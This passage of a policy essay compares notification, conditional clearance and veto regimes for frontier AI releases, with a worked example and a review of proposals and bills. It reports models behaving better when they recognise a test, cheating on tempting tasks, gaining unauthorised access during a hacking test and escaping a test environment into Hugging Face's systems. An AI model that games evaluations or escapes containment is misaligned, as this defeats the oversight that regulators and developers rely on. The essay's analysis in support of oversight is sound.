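BIS can measure a chip's speed and expect the same figure next time, but a model's low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough to find an ability that someone else will discover later.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this needn't change a model's behaviour, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says Anthropic has published little about how much it does.

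A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. On a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the experimenter added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one task.

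Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, the dispute is over whether the newer models were better trained or more aware of being tested. An official who received test results showing no problems would have the same difficulty interpreting them.

Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated. The model might also believe that real people are simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

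Under a plain veto, officials need evidence that a model is dangerous, which tests can provide. If a licensing rule instead made developers prove their models were aligned, officials would have to refuse nearly every release or accept weak proof, because nobody can yet produce strong proof. However, under a plain veto, a model that behaves well only during tests would be cleared. If that happened often, the reviewer would miss more dangerous models than the earlier error calculation assumed. Conditional clearance can reduce this problem by requiring developers to monitor real use and report what they find.

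### Danger before any release

A machine waiting for an export licence usually sits in a warehouse, but a developer starts using a new model well before launch, and the model can do harm in that time. In January 2026, the month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of the model gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

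Anthropic didn't find this incident until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three others but missed some of the tests with internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A rule requiring developers to report incidents would have produced no report for seven months, because the company didn't know about the incident. Such a rule should also require developers to keep records of internal tests and search them regularly.

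OpenAI had a similar failure in July. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated. The models reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying the models "went rogue", because that shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of release and too little on how companies deploy and contain models.

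Their argument is convincing about containment, though it doesn't remove the problem of misalignment. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face regardless of what the models were trying to do. But companies will eventually connect many of these models to real systems, and then they can't be isolated.

Government testers can cause the same kind of harm. CFIUS officials don't endanger outsiders by reading a filing, but AISI's own exercise affected real people. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on by default. An AI reviewer should have to meet the containment rules it sets for developers.

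Notification is the easiest of the three powers to extend to internal use. A developer could report when its staff start using a new model widely and how it contains the model. A veto would be harder to enforce, because outsiders can't easily see what a company does with its own computers. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, lists unsanctioned internal use among the main challenges. The proposal would require developers to get permission before training a large model.

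### Foreign models outside the review

CFIUS can review a Chinese purchase of an American company, and BIS can forbid an American company to ship a chip, but an American reviewer has no practical way to make a Chinese developer wait before it publishes a model's weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the American and British testing bodies released their results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could warn people about the model but could not delay the publication of its weights.

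In the results Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models managed six or seven. In 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, but the best closed models did so in about 20. Testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have found those models less helpful for an attack.

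Several researchers have estimated how far open-weight models are behind the frontier. Raschka and Epoch AI, a research group, compare general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compare hacking ability.

| Estimate | Date | Ability | Gap behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
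| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Four months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The two hacking estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October. In AISI's own tests, the gap had narrowed from the 6–10 months seen through most of 2025. Raschka's figure depends on the day he measured it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the gap then grew because nobody had published a better open-weight model by 3 December. He compares only public models, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

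If these gaps persist, an American block on a model with new hacking abilities might delay the spread of similar abilities by about half a year. That would be worthwhile if software companies used the time to fix the flaws such models can find. The gap could also grow, because foreign developers sometimes train their models on the answers of American ones, which they couldn't do with an unreleased model. But a 30-day review that foreign rivals didn't face would use up about a third of a 93-day lead in general ability.

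A veto over American open-weight models may achieve even less. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available for almost a month and scored higher on the general index Raschka uses. Blocking Ergo would have made sense only if it was better than Kimi at something dangerous. It may have been better at hacking, since Moonshot says it reduced Kimi's ability to hack. A reviewer should therefore compare an open-weight model with what attackers can already download, testing each dangerous ability separately.

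Foreign competition weakens a national veto more than it weakens notification. Defenders can still learn from a notice about an American model what they may soon face from models abroad, and joint testing with allies can give them some warning about the foreign models themselves.

### Problems that carry over

The older systems for reviewing investments and exports remain a good guide to several problems that have little to do with the technology. Secret evidence causes the most trouble when officials block a release, while commercial time pressure and a shortage of experts most undermine conditional clearance.

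AI developers will deal with the same few officials repeatedly, as large exporters do, whereas many foreign buyers file with CFIUS only once. A developer that breaks a promise will face the same reviewer at its next launch, which makes its promises more credible. For the same reason, it may choose not to appeal a bad decision. A reviewer can learn more about this relationship from BIS, and more about drafting conditions from CFIUS.

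### Drug and aircraft approval as rival comparisons

Drug and aircraft regulators examine the product itself and require its maker to show that it is safe. In that respect they are a better model for AI than CFIUS, which mainly examines the buyer.

American drug rules were at first closer to a plain veto. *Certified Safe* recounts how more than 100 people died in 1937 after taking a medicine containing a poisonous solvent. The manufacturer had tested its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse a drug.

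In 1960 an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. Each new submission restarted the 60-day review period, which in effect gave the FDA a veto. Doctors in other countries then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, so the restarts had prevented a disaster. In 1962 Congress extended the review period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

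Aircraft approval offers a more useful procedure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the manufacturer agree in advance on the requirements a new design must meet and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. *Certified Safe* proposes that an AI regulator and a developer draw up a similar plan while the model is still in training. The developer would then know the standard before it finished the model, which isn't possible when the threshold is classified.

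Neither comparison fits completely. Unlike an AI model, a drug keeps the same chemistry after approval and can't recognise that it is being tested. Drug trials can also take years, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5 in less than three months. Aircraft engineers can rely on well-understood physics, but *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete list of requirements for a safe frontier model, or a reliable test for each.

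Aircraft approval has failed in ways that a reviewer of AI models could repeat. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 Max as a new version of an older design and left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A reviewer of AI models with too few experts might also rely on the developer's staff, or treat a much more capable model as a routine update.

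The drug and aircraft systems both require approval, so they most strongly support a licensing rule where a mistake would be permanent, such as publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities. A reviewer that can't withhold approval could still use the FAA's procedure under a notification rule. Officials and the developer could agree on the tests before training ended, and the developer would file the results with its notice.

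## Running one release through all three designs

Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model that is very good at writing code to attack other people's computers. The developer will run it on its own machines and sell access over the internet, with safeguards that block requests for help with attacks. On day 0 the developer files a full notice and gives government testers access. It plans to launch on day 30.

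On day 12 the testers find a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, and 60 of every 100 attempts produce a working attack. They tell the developer the same day. The developer has built a filter by day 17, and by day 22 the testers know that six attempts in 100 still succeed. A full repair requires retraining the safeguards, which the developer finishes on day 37. On day 42 the testers confirm that the repair cuts the success rate to one in 100.

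In this example, the model would earn $5 million a day, including $1 million from security firms, banks and other organisations that the developer has vetted. Attackers would try the technique 100 times a day once the public had the model. The numbers are illustrative, so only the differences between the designs matter.

### Under notification

The developer must file 30 days before launch, but it may launch on day 30 whatever officials think. Officials know about the bypass from day 12 and can warn the developer, ask it to wait, or alert an agency with stronger powers.

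A careful developer would launch on day 30 with the filter and install the full repair on day 37, without waiting for the testers to check it. Attackers would get six working attacks a day for the first week and one a day after that, or 65 before day 60. A careless developer could launch without the filter and never repair anything, which would give attackers 60 a day, or 1,800 over the same period. Both developers would have obeyed the law without losing any revenue.

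### Under conditional clearance

Officials start drafting terms on day 12. By day 22 they know that the filter isn't good enough for a public launch, so they clear the release on condition that only vetted organisations use the model until the repair passes its test. Those organisations get the model on day 30 and the public gets it on day 42.

The developer loses $4 million a day for 12 days, or $48 million, although some customers will buy later. Attackers get 18 working attacks before day 60. Security firms also have 12 days to look for flaws in their own software before attackers can use the model, though an attacker might get access sooner by posing as a security firm or stealing a vetted customer's password.

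### Under a veto

Under a plain veto, the developer may launch on day 30 unless an official forbids it. The official has to decide whether six successes in 100 justify a block. If the official decides they don't, the result is the same as under notification.

If the official blocks the launch, nobody outside the company gets the model on day 30. The repair passes on day 42, the official takes three days to lift the block, and everyone gets the model on day 45. The developer loses $75 million and attackers get 15 working attacks before day 60. Compared with the staged release, the block prevents three attacks, costs the developer another $27 million and keeps the model from security firms for 15 days. The staged release is therefore the better choice unless officials distrust the vetted customers. A developer that expects a block would probably offer a staged release itself.

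| | Notification | Conditional clearance | Veto, if officials use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials know by day 22 | The filter stops most attempts but not all | The same | The same |
| What they may do | Warn, ask for a delay, alert another agency | Limit the customers and require the repair | Forbid the launch |
| Vetted customers get the model | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 45 |
| The public gets the model | Day 30 | Day 42 | Day 45 |
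| Revenue the developer loses | None | $48 million | $75 million |
| Working attacks before day 60 | 65 with a careful developer, 1,800 with a careless one | 18 | 15 |
| Main remaining risk | The developer ignores the warning | An attacker gets through the vetting | Another bypass that nobody has found, while defenders wait |

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose instead that the testers miss the bypass and an outside researcher reports it on day 33, three days after the public launch. The filter takes five days to build. If attackers also learn the technique on day 33, they get 300 working attacks before the filter is ready. Under notification, only the developer can decide to restrict access in that time. A conditional clearance can require the developer to limit the model to vetted customers again until the filter works. A veto that covers only the release is useless by then, so the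 law also has to cover continued use. Switching off the whole model would disrupt every customer, as the Fable 5 shutdown did. Officials could instead order the developer to stop the model from writing attack code for unvetted users and leave the rest running.

If the developer plans to publish the weights on day 30, the bypass hardly matters, because anyone who downloads the model can train the safeguards out of it. Officials need to know how much better the model is at hacking than those attackers can already download. Notification gives software companies 30 days to prepare. A condition works only if the developer can meet it before publication, for example by removing the dangerous ability and letting testers check that cheap retraining doesn't bring it back. If the developer can't meet the condition, only a veto can prevent a mistaken release, which nobody could undo.

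A developer might also refuse to give the testers access, which would leave them no chance of finding the bypass on day 12. Under notification, the government can fine the developer if the law requires access, but a fine of $1 million a day still leaves it $4 million better off for each day it sells the model. Under conditional clearance, a developer can stall until the deadline if silence counts as approval, so the clock shouldn't run until the testers have working access. Under a plain veto, officials would have no test result to justify blocking the release, so the law should make the refusal itself grounds for a temporary block.

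Finally, suppose the reviewer is 60 days behind, so testing starts on day 60 and testers find the bypass on day 72. If silence clears the release, the public will have had the model for 42 days by then, and attackers who found the technique at launch would have 2,520 working attacks. If silence blocks the release, every date moves back by 60 days, the public gets the model on day 102, and the developer could lose $360 million although it did nothing wrong. In this case the default rule affects the result more than the choice between conditions and a veto.

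### A graduated design

Notification placed no burden on the developer, so it suits a model that adds little danger. Conditional clearance prevented most of the attacks, and a block was justified mainly when the developer wouldn't cooperate or the release couldn't be reversed. A single law could therefore use all three, in the following order.

Developers would file a notice for each new model if they spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI or train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The notice would be due six days before anyone outside the company got access to the model, or before its own staff started using it widely. Officials would have two days to reject an incomplete notice and five to call the model in for testing. If they did neither, the developer could go ahead on day 6.

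A model would need clearance if it beat the best freely downloadable model by a published margin on tests of hacking, biology or chemical weapons, or if its safeguards were weaker than the ones officials had already examined. The developer would have to file 30 days before release, and officials would have those 30 days to test the model and set conditions. They would publish a standard set of conditions in advance, including 30 days of access for vetted customers only.

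An official outside the testing team could block a release if no enforceable condition would reduce the risk of a named harm enough, or if the developer had refused access. For a hosted model, the block would lapse after 30 days unless a more senior official renewed it in writing, with reasons and a new test. If the developer still refused access, the senior official could cite the refusal instead of a new test. A block on publishing weights would last six months before it needed renewal.

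If officials had not decided on a hosted model by day 30, the model would be cleared automatically on the standard conditions. They could extend the deadline once, by 14 days, if they gave written reasons. For a model with published weights, an unfinished review would instead go to a senior official, who would have ten days to decide.

A developer could appeal a block within five days to an official who hadn't signed it, and that official would have ten days to decide. A federal court with access to the classified record would then have 30 days to rule. Those periods add up to 45 days, so a first block would often lapse before the court ruled. The law should let the court rule even after the block lapses, because officials could issue the same order against the next model.

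In the original case, this design gives the same result as conditional clearance. With the 60-day backlog and the extension, vetted customers would get the model on day 44 and the public stage would open on day 74. The testers would find the bypass on day 72, in time to object. By day 74 the developer would have lost up to $190 million because officials were slow. If the backlog were slightly longer, the bypass would reach the public.

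The weakest point is the five-day sort at the start. It relies on the developer's own scores, which may be too low if the developer tests carelessly or the model hides an ability. Officials could run automated tests on every model and full tests on a random sample, but they would still miss some of these errors. Such errors are harder to notice, and therefore to correct, than a backlog.

### What the companies propose

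OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to notification. Once the Commerce Department's testing centre has enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo an evaluation there before public release. The centre could recommend changes but couldn't approve or block the launch. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed its statutory deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. OpenAI doesn't suggest how long the deadline should be.

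In the worked example, a careless developer could still launch on day 30 without the filter, though it would have to admit what the testers had found. The admission would embarrass the developer and might also alert attackers that a bypass exists.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows the blueprint's title, points out that the requirement would constrain developers least when the centre was busiest. Khan suggests funding the centre according to its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. OpenAI says in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the centre can help prevent harm, instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. Yet under OpenAI's own blueprint, a developer that ignored a warning would face only publicity and later liability.

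Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would go further. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it. The framework gives legislators a range of enforcement options, under which an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

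Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency. One is to make it sue for each of these remedies. In an emergency it could impose temporary measures, which would end if a court didn't uphold them. Another is to let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an independent evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk "as deployed", and not on its own assessment of risk.

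Under that wording, the testers' discovery on day 12 might not count, because the model isn't yet deployed and the testers may not have been acting as the independent evaluator. The evaluator's regular job is to review the latest risk report, which could be months old. Anthropic proposes no waiting period before launch, so the threat of losing the next release might deter a careless developer more than any power to stop this one.

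### What the bills in Congress would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the most detailed blocking power. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, that means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

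The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too immediate. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would bear the burden of showing that the evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. A block could therefore last 135 days before its first renewal. Courts could review a final order, but could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims.

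The bill would give officials much less early warning. A developer would publish its report on a new model before or at launch, so officials might not learn about the model until launch day. Licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers at least every six months, but the bill doesn't require them to test each model 30 days before launch. In the worked case, the government might not find the bypass until customers had the model.

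Suppose officials did learn of it in time and the Secretary ordered a block on day 30. When the repair passed on day 42, the developer could apply to have the order lifted. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer, so the public might wait until day 56. The Secretary could also limit the order to particular users or uses, which would allow the staged release that worked better.

Two of the bill's drafting choices need attention. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the department had published relevant methods, so a department that published none could act without an assessment. The bill also lets officials raise its 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient.

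An exclusivity clause would forbid any official, including the President, from using another law to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the June export letter. But an official who cited a lesser danger, such as a foreign army gaining a small advantage, could argue that the clause didn't apply.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add containment rules, after OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems. The bill was still in committee in early September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

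The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) dates from the same day in July and has the same deadline. It would require large AI companies to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a smaller restriction. The bypass on day 12 wouldn't trigger that power, because the department could act only after an incident outside testing, such as a model resisting shutdown or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

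A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The fine for ignoring an order could reach $20 million a day, four times what the developer in the worked case earns a day.

The Great American AI Act is a longer draft by the main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that it was 269 pages long and would override state laws on AI development for three years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would establish the testing centre in law and have frontier developers audited by licensed private organisations. Much of the centre's work would be guidelines, voluntary standards and evaluations. The draft lists no section on emergency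 orders. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes July's FRONTIER Act as part of the same effort.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft act could displace several state laws, including those on frontier developers. Khan sees a similar danger in OpenAI's plan. If Congress cancels state rules before the federal tests exist, developers could operate for years without either.

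### Starting before training

*Certified Safe*, Salvador's 2024 proposal for licensing frontier AI, would involve the regulator much earlier. Before training, the developer would need permission covering its timetable, security and expected gains in ability. If the finished model met all the requirements agreed during training, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating where and how the developer could release it.

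In the worked case, the developer would have no right to launch on day 30. Because of the bypass, the model would presumably fail a safeguards requirement, and the public would wait for it at least until the repair passed on day 42. But by then officials would have been familiar with the model for months and might have found the bypass sooner.

A government can also ask for notice of training without requiring permission. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. No model had crossed that threshold when Salvador wrote. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials would have known from such a notice that the model in the worked case was coming, but it would have given them no power to act on day 12.

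| Proposal | Power over a release | Trigger | Clock | Appeal | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compulsory test, no block | Most capable models | Deadline not specified; silence clears | None, since nothing stops the launch | Company proposal, June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Fines, bans on further releases, restrictions on use | Listed violations by a large developer | No wait before launch | Fast court review | Company proposal, June 2026 |
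| FRONTIER Act | Block or partial restriction | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing, then court | In committee, early September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown or restriction after release | A serious incident outside testing | 5 days to reconsider; silence refuses | Federal appeals court | Introduced, July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Audits and evaluations; no section on blocking | 10²⁶ operations and over $50 million in revenue | No waiting period listed for government tests | No blocking order to appeal | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
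| *Certified Safe* | Approval before training and release | Large planned training run | Tied to stages of development | Left to the eventual statute | Academic proposal, 2024 |
| Biden's 2023 order | Notice only | Planned run above 10²⁶ operations | Continuing reports | None needed | Revoked in January 2025 |

None of the seven combines early access for government testers, enforceable conditions and a short block with a fixed deadline for the reviewer. OpenAI's plan could supply the compulsory test, and the FRONTIER Act could supply the hearing and the renewals.

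### The case for no mandatory review

Opponents of mandatory review can point out that a careful developer would fix the bypass without any law. Mandatory review would delay harmless releases as well as dangerous ones, and a foreign company might publish a similar model a few months later anyway. The developers with the most to lose from a scandal already volunteer for government testing.

A mandatory review could also protect large companies from competition. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Khan worries that the tests and audits in OpenAI's plan could act as a "tollbooth" for startups trying to reach the frontier, depending on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

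Another difficulty is that, as Khan notes, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. If a law required proof on either, officials would have wide discretion and developers would have little idea how to comply. That is a good reason to begin compulsory testing with hacking, where testers can at least check whether an attack works.

Legislators have so far preferred light rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled companies' existing practice became law. This helps predict which bills will pass but doesn't show which rules would stop a careless developer.

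Voluntary review depends on the developer's goodwill. In the worked case, that goodwill made the difference between 65 working attacks and 1,800. Commerce could also block a model by export letter, even without a statute. Mandatory review is hardest to justify for a hosted model that is no better at hacking than one attackers can already download. For such a model, the graduated design would normally require only a notice and a six-day wait.
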